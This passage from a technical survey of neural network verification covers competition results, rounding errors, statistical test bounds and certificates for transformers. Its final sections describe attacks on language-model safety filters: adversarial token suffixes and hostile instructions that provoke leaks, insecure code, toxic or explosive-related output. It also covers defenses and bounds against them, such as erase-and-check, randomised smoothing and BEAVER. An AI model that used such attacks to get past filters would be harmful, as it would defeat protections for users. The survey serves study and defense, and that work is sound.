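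In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, or 5%. Those checks alone used about 35 days of computing time.

Certified accuracy is 13 to 25 percentage points below standard accuracy, and timeouts explain only part of the difference. For the normal CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, the difference is 17.5 points. Even if every image that timed out were robust, about 11 points would remain, because a small change to the other images can change the label the network gives them.

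Because of the timeouts, it is also unclear which of the two CIFAR-10 networks is more robust at ε = 2/255. The true share of robust images is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the normal network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one. The normal network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but that lead could come entirely from the verifier's difficulty with wide networks.

Timeouts were rarer at ε = 8/255 than at 2/255, although the domain is four times as wide in every direction. A wider domain makes a given network harder to verify, but the networks differed between the two settings. Training against the larger ε probably forces a network into a simpler form that is easier to bound. The lower standard accuracy at 8/255, about 57% compared with about 84% at 2/255, is consistent with this.

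For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 checks, including 18 that had timed out at 1,000 seconds. With about six minutes per check, α,β-CROWN settled 38 and vibecheck 33.

### Wrong answers and how they come to light

Eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one wrong answer in the main track. Agate gave 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the program's counterexamples. The other twelve programs together gave 180 wrong answers and about 24,100 correct ones, an error rate of 0.7%.

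The true error rate could be higher, because a program loses points for a false proof only if another program supplies a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the proof counts as correct.

On the vision-transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. It finished tenth overall, settled only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 checks and gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 claims may all be true, but the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all checks with a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would have received the same score. The proposers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

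SobolBox received full marks on two benchmarks without proving anything. It samples the domain, searches for the network's largest and smallest outputs, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds satisfy it. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". The networks in those two benchmarks have two and four inputs, few enough for a search to cover the domain well, as 100,000 samples did for the 9-bus grid. NNV and n2v can also use a statistical method whose guarantees are only probabilistic.

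Planted counterexamples make false proofs easier to detect. The α,β-CROWN team built the SoundnessBench benchmark, where some of the 60 checks have planted counterexamples that gradient searches seldom find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, vibecheck found 39 and PyRAT found 7. SuperSimple, which relies on a gradient search, found none. NeuralSAT found 13 but gave 8 wrong answers. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer in the main track was also on this benchmark.

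The logic puzzle benchmark is a similar test, because its proposer knew in advance that 50 of the 100 puzzles have a solution. Four programs answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple got 14 wrong and CORA got one wrong.

vibecheck had no wrong answers in the main track, although an AI agent had written most of its code. This is good evidence that it has no frequent, obvious bugs. It can't rule out a rare one, for the same reason that a clean test set can't rule out a rare violation.

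### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network as if it computed with real numbers, but computers round almost every result. As *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains, rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Two computers that add the same weighted sum in different orders can produce different outputs, and a proof about real numbers does not strictly apply to either computer.

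Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to attack verifiers. For an already trained network, they efficiently found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. In principle, a dishonest supplier could use such a construction to obtain a certificate for an unsafe network.

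For an ordinary network with a bound of several per unit, rounding errors are usually far too small to matter. They matter more when a claim holds only narrowly, as with the Lyapunov condition near its target, where Li and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 0.000001.

A verifier can account for rounding by widening its bounds to include every possible error. PyRAT's developers say it is sound in this sense on a CPU, but they entered it on a GPU machine. Another option is to verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 such test problems in C and uses them to compare eight general-purpose software verifiers. Its largest networks have 170,000 parameters, about 800 times fewer than VGG-16.

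Rounding also affects the judging of counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the stated conditions within a small tolerance. This effectively enlarged the input domain, so one program could correctly prove a claim while another had a counterexample to it accepted. In 2026, the input had to lie exactly within the domain, and the organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output clearly violated the property, the counterexample counted, and any program that had claimed a proof lost points. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earned full points, but programs that had claimed a proof lost none.

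Contradictory answers both earned points at least once, in a secondary track where the programs checked 50 claims about a network for adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN proved 34 claims and refuted 16, while vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17, so at least one claim had both a reported proof and an accepted counterexample. None of the three lost points, so the counterexample must have fallen within the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in such borderline cases can depend on the software that runs the network.

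### Proofs that another program can check

If a verifier answers only "proved", users have to trust thousands of lines of complicated code. If it also outputs its proof, a much simpler program can check the result. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker and proved it sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*.

Their method uses Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. If a set of inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction. In the faulty three-ReLU network, the case with the second ReLU off and the third on requires x ≤ 0.6 and x ≥ 0.98. Writing the latter as −x ≤ −0.98 and adding the two gives

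0 ≤ −0.38,

which is false, so the case contains no inputs. The verifier may have searched for a long time to find the right weights, here 1 and 1, but the checker only has to multiply and add. It can do so with exact fractions, which removes the checker's own rounding errors. A complete proof needs such a set of weights for every case that the verifier split off and ruled out, so proofs for hard problems can become very long.

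VNN-COMP does not yet require checkable proofs, though its organisers name this as a long-term goal. Checking these proofs would expose a false claim even if no other program found a counterexample. The proofs would still need to account for rounding in the network itself, because a property proved for exact real numbers can fail on the computer that runs the network.

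## What random test samples can guarantee

Testing works on networks of any size and type, and it runs the real software, with its rounding errors and everything connected to it. If the test inputs are drawn at random from the conditions the network will face, testing also guarantees an upper bound on how often the network fails.

### Failure rates after clean tests

Suppose a network breaks a limit on a fraction p of inputs, and an engineer tests it on n independent random inputs. The probability that all n tests are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

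(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If 5,000 random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.06% with 95% confidence. More generally, if n tests produce no failures and the engineer accepts a probability β of being wrong, the bound is ln(1/β)/n. Reducing β from one in 20 to one in a billion makes the bound only about seven times as high. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula for its simplicity and sharpness.

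The formula does not depend on the number of loads or weights. The AC study by Giraud and colleagues tested each network on 5,000 load patterns, and its power networks never violated the active-power limits. The 0.06% bound therefore applies to each of them, on the 793-bus grid as well as the 57-bus grid.

If k tests fail, the bound is the largest p for which k or fewer failures would still have probability β. Two failures in 5,000 tests raise the 95% bound to 0.13%. The tests also must not be used to choose the network. An engineer who tests 20 networks and keeps one with no failures must correct for that choice, which doubles the bound from about 0.06% to about 0.12%.

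Whether 0.06% is low enough depends on how often the network runs. A proxy that dispatches a grid every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year and could fail on 63 of them. A language model that answers a billion requests a day could fail on 600,000 of them.

### The size of the remaining failures

A low failure rate puts almost no limit on how bad the failures are. Dietrich and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Let the inputs be spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and let the violation change by at most L per unit of distance. A cone-shaped peak of height h and slope L then covers a smaller ball of radius h/L, which takes up a fraction (h/L)ᵈ of the volume. A failure rate of ε therefore allows a peak of height

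h = L·ε^(1/d).

At ε = 0.06%, the peak can reach 0.0006L with one input, 0.23L with five and 0.93L with 99. Even a cone that filled the whole ball would peak at L, so with 99 inputs the clean tests rule out very little. Lowering the possible peak to 0.5L in that case would take about 2 × 10³⁰ clean tests. A trained network may behave much better than this cone, but we cannot establish that from the tests alone.

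Sampling has the same difficulty with feedback controllers. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) study how many random runs it takes to map all the states a system can reach. If nearby paths may drift apart by a factor of up to 2.7, and the map may be off by a tenth of the starting region's radius, then by their formula some systems with six state variables need at least 7 million runs for 95% confidence, and some with 12 need 46 trillion. In their robot-arm experiments, picking informative starting points worked better than random sampling, but its accuracy still fell as the number of dimensions grew.

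Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, compared random testing with a targeted search in a simulation. Their networks run some layers on optical hardware, and 32 of its properties, such as the alignment of a lens, can each vary within a tolerance. For each of the 120 networks, the search found a device within these tolerances whose error was 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest error among 1,000 random devices. Since no random device had an error as large as the one the search found, the probability of drawing one that does is at most 0.37% for each network.

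More random tests helped little. For four of the networks, the researchers drew 100,000 random devices, but the largest error was still only 47% to 68% of the one the search had found. The tolerances were representative values, not measurements of real hardware, so the exact factors may not hold for physical devices.

### Thresholds that few inputs exceed

Random tests can put an upper bound on the size of most failures, but not all. Nuclear engineers often use the largest result from 59 random runs as a limit. The probability that all 59 runs miss the worst 5% of cases is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so with 95% confidence, at most 5% of cases exceed the largest result. In all 39 heat-exchanger models that Roy and colleagues examined, the search found an error above this limit.

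Conformal prediction generalises the idea to results of any rank. The engineer runs m fresh tests, sorts the violations from smallest to largest, and takes as the threshold the one with rank

ℓ = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The next violation is equally likely to fall into any of the m + 1 places in the order, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most ε. With 999 tests and ε = 1%, the rank is 990. If the violation with that rank is 12 MW, the next violation will be at most 12 MW with a probability of at least 99%.

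That 99% is an average over all the test sets the engineer might have drawn, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. The probability that more than a fraction ε of inputs exceed the threshold is

Σ C(m, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to m − ℓ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m tests. For the second-largest of 8,000 violations and ε = 0.1%, this comes to 0.3%. With 99.7% confidence, then, at most one input in 1,000 exceeds that violation.

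The scenario approach covers cases where the samples also determine the design. Suppose an operator gives each of the 19 generators on the 118-bus grid a safety margin just large enough for N sampled load patterns. The margins fit those samples by construction, so the absence of failures among them is weaker evidence. If the design problem is convex and has d adjustable numbers, the probability that more than a fraction ε of future loads break the design is at most

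Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

With a single margin, this is (1 − ε)ᴺ, the same as for clean tests. With 5,000 samples, the 95% bound on the failure rate is 0.06% for one margin and 0.53% for 19.

One outlier can force a large margin, so a variant of the method lets the designer discard some samples in return for a weaker guarantee. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) give an example where the designer can discard six of 1,047 samples, with a permitted failure rate of 5% and a one-in-a-billion chance that the guarantee is wrong. They also prove that conformal prediction and this variant give identical results when their settings match.

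For a finished design, the paper recommends counting failures on fresh tests. In its example with 1,500 tests, this gave an average bound of 2.26% on the failure rate, compared with 2.80% for conformal prediction. Conformal prediction has to fix its error rate before the tests, so using the observed number of failures loosens its bound.

### Conformal methods in network verifiers

Conformal prediction is the statistical method that Ladner and colleagues list for the verifiers NNV and n2v, which can use it on networks that are too large for their proofs. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, apply it to networks that label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian:

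1. They run the network on about 4,000 randomly perturbed copies of an image and enclose the outputs in the smallest convex region that contains them.
2. They run 8,000 more copies and measure how far each output lies outside that region.
3. They use conformal prediction to choose a margin and enlarge the region by it.
4. They call a pixel robust if its original label has the highest score everywhere in the enlarged region.

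For three networks with 5 to 15 million parameters, this took 6 to 18 minutes on average. With 99.7% confidence, the result is guaranteed to hold for at least 99.9% of perturbations from the chosen random distribution. The paper calls these perturbations adversarial, but an attacker does not choose at random. A pixel that counts as robust may still change its label under a carefully chosen perturbation.

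*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) combines sampling with bound propagation. It estimates the range of each unit's input from random samples, which gives narrower ranges than a proof would. This tightens the final bound, but the bound holds only for a stated fraction of inputs, with a stated confidence. Venzke and colleagues also relied on samples when they fixed ReLUs that never switched in their data, but they did not state a probability for the result.

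### Extrapolating from the largest errors

The next random error exceeds the largest of N earlier ones with probability 1/(N + 1), as Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, point out. They try to estimate by how much. Under mild conditions, errors above a high enough threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If k of the N test errors exceed u and no error can exceed x*, then

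P(error > x) ≈ (k/N) · (1 − (x − u)/(x* − u))^(−1/γ),

where γ is a negative number that describes the shape of the tail. The engineer estimates both γ and x* from the k largest errors. Suppose 1% of errors exceed 100 MW, and the fit gives x* = 200 MW and γ = −0.5. The exponent is then 2, so errors above 150 MW have a probability of 0.25% and errors above 190 MW a probability of 0.01%.

Junike and Oesting tested the method on a network that prices financial options from five inputs, with 100,000 cases in each test set. The estimates were accurate for errors with probabilities between 0.25% and 0.01%, but unreliable for rarer ones. A test set of that size should contain about ten errors beyond the 0.01% level, so the estimates became unreliable soon after the data ran out.

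The formula assumes that the tail keeps the same shape from the largest observed errors to its end. A separate fault in a region that no sample reached breaks this assumption, because none of the k largest errors come from it. This happened in the optical simulations. For two of the four networks with 100,000 random devices, Roy and colleagues fitted a tail that ended below an error their search had already found, so x* underestimated the worst case.

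An earlier dispute over the same weakness concerned CLEVER, a score introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) for how much an image must change before a classifier's label can change. CLEVER applies extreme-value theory to sampled gradients to estimate how quickly the network's outputs can vary. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) records Ian Goodfellow's objection that the score is not sound because it only approximates a lower bound on the required change.

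### Why samples miss the corners

In a piecewise linear network, changing a load in one direction makes a violation steadily worse until the load reaches its limit or a ReLU switches. Bad cases therefore tend to have many loads at their limits, and Venzke and colleagues found their worst cases on the boundary of the domain.

Random samples almost never look like this. With 99 independent uniform loads, the probability that every load lies in the top or bottom tenth of its range is 0.2⁹⁹, or about 6 in 10⁷⁰. A typical sample has about 20 loads there, and even the most extreme of 100,000 samples would probably have fewer than 40.

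Engineers can sample the corners directly, but 99 loads give 2⁹⁹ corners. Roy and colleagues tried random corners on 24 of their networks, using as many evaluations as the search did. For eight networks, the largest error at the sampled corners was within 10% of the error the search found. For some of the others, the search found an error up to 1.9 times as large.

### Whether unrealistic worst cases matter

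An extreme combination of inputs that random sampling never reaches may also never occur in practice. Loads on a real grid rise and fall together because they follow the weather and the time of day. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* uses test data with a correlation of 0.75 between loads, but its certificates also cover cases in which one town uses its maximum load while the next uses only 60% of its maximum.

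If two loads are independent, there is a 1% chance that the first is in its highest tenth while the second is in its lowest tenth. If they follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.75, the chance is below 0.02%, and patterns that need many such pairs are far rarer. An operator who rejects a network because of such a pattern may give up a fast and accurate tool without improving safety.

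This is a good objection to the box but a weaker one to worst-case bounds in general, because the input domain can have a more realistic shape. Limits on the total load, or on the difference between neighbouring loads, are linear inequalities. Together they reduce the box to a smaller polytope, a region with flat sides, and a MILP solver can take them as extra constraints. The competition's standard format for such problems did not support linear arithmetic constraints until version 2.0, which Ladner and colleagues describe as new in 2026.

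The operator then needs evidence that real loads stay inside the polytope, and random samples can provide it. If 5,000 independent load patterns all lie inside, fewer than about 0.06% of future ones will lie outside, provided conditions stay the same. A program can also check each new pattern against the inequalities almost instantly and send any outside the polytope to a conventional solver, so that the certified bound applies to every decision the network makes.

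However, a heat wave, a new data centre or a change in electricity prices can make a rare load pattern common. If a network fails on a pattern that made up 0.05% of the test distribution, and that pattern starts to occur every afternoon, the network will fail every afternoon. The 0.06% bound was correct for the old distribution, but it no longer applies. A certificate remains valid as long as the loads stay within its domain, however often each pattern occurs.

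Probabilities estimated from random samples also no longer apply when someone chooses the inputs. An attacker who can influence loads or falsify measurements will look for inputs that cause violations, and gradient search makes them easy to find. An optimiser can also find such inputs when nobody intends harm. If a planner uses a proxy to find the cheapest site for a new factory, the planner's software will favour sites where the proxy breaks limits, because breaking a limit can make a dispatch look cheaper.

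The failure rate should be the deciding measure when the inputs come from a stable process that nobody manipulates and each failure does limited damage. The number of tests then depends on the rate the operator can accept. With one dispatch every five minutes, one failure in ten years is a rate of about one in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher takes about 3 million tests without a failure, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not in a flight-test programme.

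A learned decision maker should be judged by a certified bound when a single failure could black out a region or bring down an aircraft, or when someone can choose the inputs. If the bound is too loose to be useful, as it was for the ordinary 793-bus voltage network, no number of clean random tests can replace it. The operator can still check each decision as it is made, as the hybrid dispatch solver does.

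## Certificates obtained for language models

Researchers have proved bounds for language models with up to 70 billion parameters, but each proof covers the responses to a single prompt. For models that process text, proofs over a continuous set of inputs, like those for power grids, exist only for sentiment classifiers with six layers or fewer.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A classifier computes a label from the embeddings. A chatbot computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A violation can be a wrong label from a classifier or a chatbot response that breaks a rule. Certificates for chatbots usually bound the probability of such a response.

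### How attention loosens a bound

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which combine tokens through attention. An attention head computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each token's embedding, all of them lists of numbers. The token in question gives every token j a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d and aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ),

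where d is the length of the lists. The head outputs the weighted average Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ.

Suppose a token's embedding is a single number x between −1 and 1, which also serves as its query and its key. Its attention score with itself is x², which is never negative. A verifier that uses only the ranges of the query and the key doesn't use the fact that they are equal, so its lower bound on the score is −1. The McCormick envelope used for AC power also gives a lower bound of −1 at x = 0. If the only other token has a score of 0, the first token's true weight is always at least 50%, but the verifier's lower bound is 27%. If x can range from −2 to 2, the true minimum is still 50%, but the verifier's lower bound falls to 2%.

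The head then multiplies this weight by a value that also depends on x, and the next layer starts from the widened ranges. Splitting the range at x = 0 would remove the error in the score, but an embedding in even a small language model has hundreds of numbers, each with its own range to split.

### Sentiment classifiers with up to six layers

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) extended bound propagation to transformers. They trained classifiers with one to three layers to label short texts from the Yelp and SST datasets as positive or negative. They then looked for the largest ε for which they could prove that moving one word's embedding a distance of up to ε in any direction leaves the label unchanged. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the closest one that changed the label.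 The table gives averages over ten test sentences.

| Layers | Yelp: certified distance | Yelp: closest label-changing word | SST: certified distance | SST: closest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

The true safe distance lies between the certified distance and the distance to a word that changes the label. On Yelp, the certified distance fell to less than a sixth of its value as the network went from one layer to three, while the distance to a label-changing word hardly changed, so most of the drop probably comes from looser bounds. Interval arithmetic did far worse, with a certified distance of less than a billionth at three layers. Shi and colleagues removed part of the usual normalisation step to make the bounds tighter, and left out pretrained models such as Google's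 BERT because they were too hard to bound tightly. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) looked for the exact size of the smallest change that alters a label, rather than a lower bound on it.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improved the bounds on the products of queries and keys. The 2020 method always used the same one of the McCormick envelope's two upper planes, U₁ and U₂. The smaller of the two at each point is a tighter upper bound, but it has a crease where the planes meet, so bound propagation cannot use it directly. The researchers write this minimum as U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂) and replace the ReLU with a linear lower bound of slope α. The result is the plane (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, and gradient steps search for the best α for each product, as in α-CROWN.

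The researchers tested this method, BuFFeT, with ten models on 1,400 tasks, each of which changed only one word. The largest model had six layers and, judging by its layer sizes, about 9 million weights besides its word embeddings. The others included TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. BuFFeT did about as well as the 2020 method on one-layer models. In the best cases, it certified distances 3.6 times as large as the 2020 method did at six layers, and 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT.

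### Whether softmax or the product is to blame

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) identifies softmax attention as the reason transformers are harder to verify than simpler networks, and solves one part of that problem exactly. Given a range for each attention score, it finds the largest possible softmax-weighted average of a set of fixed numbers. The maximum occurs when the tokens with the largest numbers have scores at the top of their ranges and all other tokens have scores at the bottom. Only the cut-off between the two groups is unknown, so with 128 tokens there are 129 candidates to check instead of 2¹²⁸.

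No method that uses only the ranges of the scores can give a tighter bound. Any remaining looseness must come from information the ranges leave out, mainly that the scores and the values all depend on the same text.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion. If the query is fixed, a computer can efficiently find the exact worst case of an attention head. If the query also varies and the embeddings range over boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. The difficulty comes from the product of query and key, as in the x² example, not from softmax.

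Ataei also gives a bound whose error shrinks with the square of the permitted change. The range of the head's output shrinks only in proportion to the change, so the bound becomes relatively tighter for smaller changes. On all 144 heads of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 small, it was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each of these bounds covers only one head and changes to that head's own inputs, so it does not limit what GPT-2 might write. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove related statements about attention, for example that the same tokens keep the highest weights throughout a neighbourhood of inputs.

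Memory is also a limit, though probably a lesser one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, ran CROWN on a network with more than a billion weights in a single hidden layer. The run needed 27 GB on one graphics processor, or 13.5 GB on each of two. On deeper networks, however, dividing the work this way loosened the bounds, by about 750 units in a six-layer example. A second method that divides only the storage of the weights left the bounds unchanged but saved less memory.

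### A proven accuracy for a toy transformer

A certificate can also bound an average. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on a transformer's accuracy over all its possible inputs. The model has one attention head and about 8,300 weights. It takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest.

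There are only 64⁴ such inputs, about 16.8 million, so it is feasible to run the model on all of them and compute its exact accuracy. Accuracy averaged 99.92% over 151 trained models, or about 13,000 wrong answers per model. This brute-force proof gives a tight bound, but it is long and becomes infeasible for longer inputs.

Shorter proofs rely on knowing how the model works. The researchers found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to. They could therefore check only sequences of at most three different numbers, instead of every input: the largest, the last and one other. Even shorter proofs do not check these sequences one by one.

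| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Rely further on the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third takes only 16 times fewer operations than the second and loses 25 percentage points.

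The losses come from the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. In the matrix that sets the attention scores, the main pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next one, and the remainder hardly matters on real inputs. But a proof must cover the case where the remainders in all parts of the model combine in the worst possible way. With cruder bounds on the remainders, one version of the proof guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues expect this accumulation of unexplained errors to be a key obstacle for larger models.

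A certified average says little about individual failures. The 95.31% proof would hold even if the model got 780,000 inputs wrong.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the same method to compare explanations of another kind of toy network. Its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did. So far people have written such proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) names this as the main bottleneck for larger models. That paper proposes deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, but it has not yet completed a formal proof this way.

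### Boxes of embeddings and sets of sentences

Most points in a region of embeddings correspond to no text, whereas every point in a box of loads is a load pattern that a grid could face. The three-layer Yelp classifier has a certified distance of 0.072, and the closest word that changes the label is about 1.09 away. If no other word lies within 0.072, the certificate covers no real sentence except the original.

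A proof isn't necessary for changes to a single word, because a 32-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 words give fewer than a million variants, and a computer can run the classifier on all of them. Changing two words gives about 450 billion variants, so a proof would be useful, but the certified distance for two words on the three-layer Yelp model is only 0.035.

The safeNLP benchmark, from the verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, also applies ordinary verifiers to language. A separate language model turns each whole sentence into a single embedding, which a small network then classifies. The verifier analyses only the small network, over boxes of embeddings. α,β-CROWN settled all of these checks in 2026.

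A box drawn around the embeddings of a sentence and its paraphrases can include points that are not paraphrases and leave out some that are. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, and a question and its paraphrase sit at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (1, 0), which may belong to no sentence or to one with a different meaning, so a counterexample there may be harmless. A paraphrase that nobody thought of may lie at (1.2, 0.5), outside the box, and the certificate does not cover it. An operator can test whether a new sentence's embedding falls inside a certified box before relying on the proof.

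### Filters with a guarantee against added text

An attacker can sometimes get a harmful request past a safety filter by adding a string of meaningless tokens. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a defense called erase-and-check, which erases tokens from the prompt in many ways, runs the filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags the full prompt or any shortened version.

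The guarantee does not require analysing the filter's network. If the attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure rejects the altered request whenever the filter recognises the original as harmful. If the filter catches 95% of a set of harmful requests in plain form, the procedure catches at least 95% of them under this attack.

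The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens with at most 20 added ones, the filter has to run

- 21 times if the added tokens are all at the end;
- 1,811 times if they form one block anywhere in the prompt;
- about 7 × 10²⁰ times if they can be scattered.

According to the paper, the method's main limitation is running time, and its accuracy on safe prompts falls as the erased length grows, because each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. If a filter had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each version, 21 checks would reject 19% of safe prompts. The guarantee does not cover reworded requests or requests that the filter misses in plain form.

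Randomised smoothing guards against replaced tokens instead of added ones. It classifies many random copies of a text, each with most tokens hidden, and takes a majority vote. If each copy shows k of the n tokens and an attacker replaces m of them, the share of copies that show none of the replaced tokens is

C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n tokens. With 100 tokens, 10 visible and 3 replaced, this share is 73%, so the attack can change at most 27% of the votes. If 80% of the copies of the original text vote "harmful", a majority still do after any such attack.

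In practice, an engineer estimates the 80% from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. It applies to the vote, not to a single run of the classifier, which sees more of the text and may still be easy to fool. Both methods protect a filter placed in front of a chatbot, but they don't limit what the chatbot writes if a prompt gets through.

### Bounds on the responses to one prompt

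For a fixed prompt, the possible responses form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the model computes every branch's probability exactly, apart from rounding. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this tree to bound the probability that a response breaks a rule. Suppose a search of the tree has found rule-breaking responses with a total probability of 50% and acceptable ones with 20%, and has not yet explored the remaining 30%. The probability of a violation is then between 50% and 80%.

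BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished response. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves all responses above a given probability in fewer runs of the model. The bounds are valid no matter when the search stops.

The researchers tested whether five models would leak email addresses, write insecure code or use toxic language, with 300 prompts for each task. They combined each request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the results do not describe ordinary use. The next table gives the results for toxicity, judged by an automatic classifier. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of a toxic response is provably above 10%, and as safe if it is provably at most 10%.

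| Model | Parameters | Average probability of a toxic response | Risky | Safe | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 9% to 32% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 68% to 97% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 61% to 99.6% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 21% to 43% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 76% to 98% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

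Llama-3.3-70B appears to be the largest language model with a sound bound. On that model, BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt and proved 279 prompts risky. With the same budget, a verifier that drew responses at random and added up their probabilities proved 34 risky.

The method can handle such a large model because it runs the network without analysing its layers. Response length does limit it, and the longest responses in these tests had 32 tokens. If the most likely token had a 90% chance at every step, the most likely response would have a probability of 3.4% at 32 tokens and about 10⁻²³ at 500. At 500 tokens, almost all the probability would lie in responses that no search could reach, so the bounds would stay close to 0% and 100%.

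A prompt can also count as "safe" here and still produce a toxic response one time in ten. The method needs the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can use it only on models with published weights, though developers could apply it to their own models.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) look for much rarer responses but give only a one-sided bound. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless responses, then search first along branches that resemble the harmful ones. A poor guess about which branches to search first slows the search but doesn't make the bound wrong.

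In one test, Wadhwa and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted any response that named one of three chemicals as harmful. The search proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 4 in 10 million. Sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses, which gave an upper limit of 5.2% at 95% confidence. The true probability could lie anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The rule was also crude, because it would count a refusal that mentioned one of the chemicals as harmful. The researchers point out that a lower bound on harm can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

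### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

A bound for one prompt becomes a statement about many if the prompts are a random sample. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts per task from a large set of combinations of requests and hostile instructions. From the number that BEAVER proved risky, the standard formula for counts gives a lower limit on the risky share of the whole set, with 95% confidence:

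- for email addresses, at least 42% of prompts are risky for each of the five models;
- for insecure code, at least 27% for each model and at least 46% for Llama-3.3-70B;
- for toxicity, at least 14% for Qwen3-4B, 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 83% to 90% for the other three.

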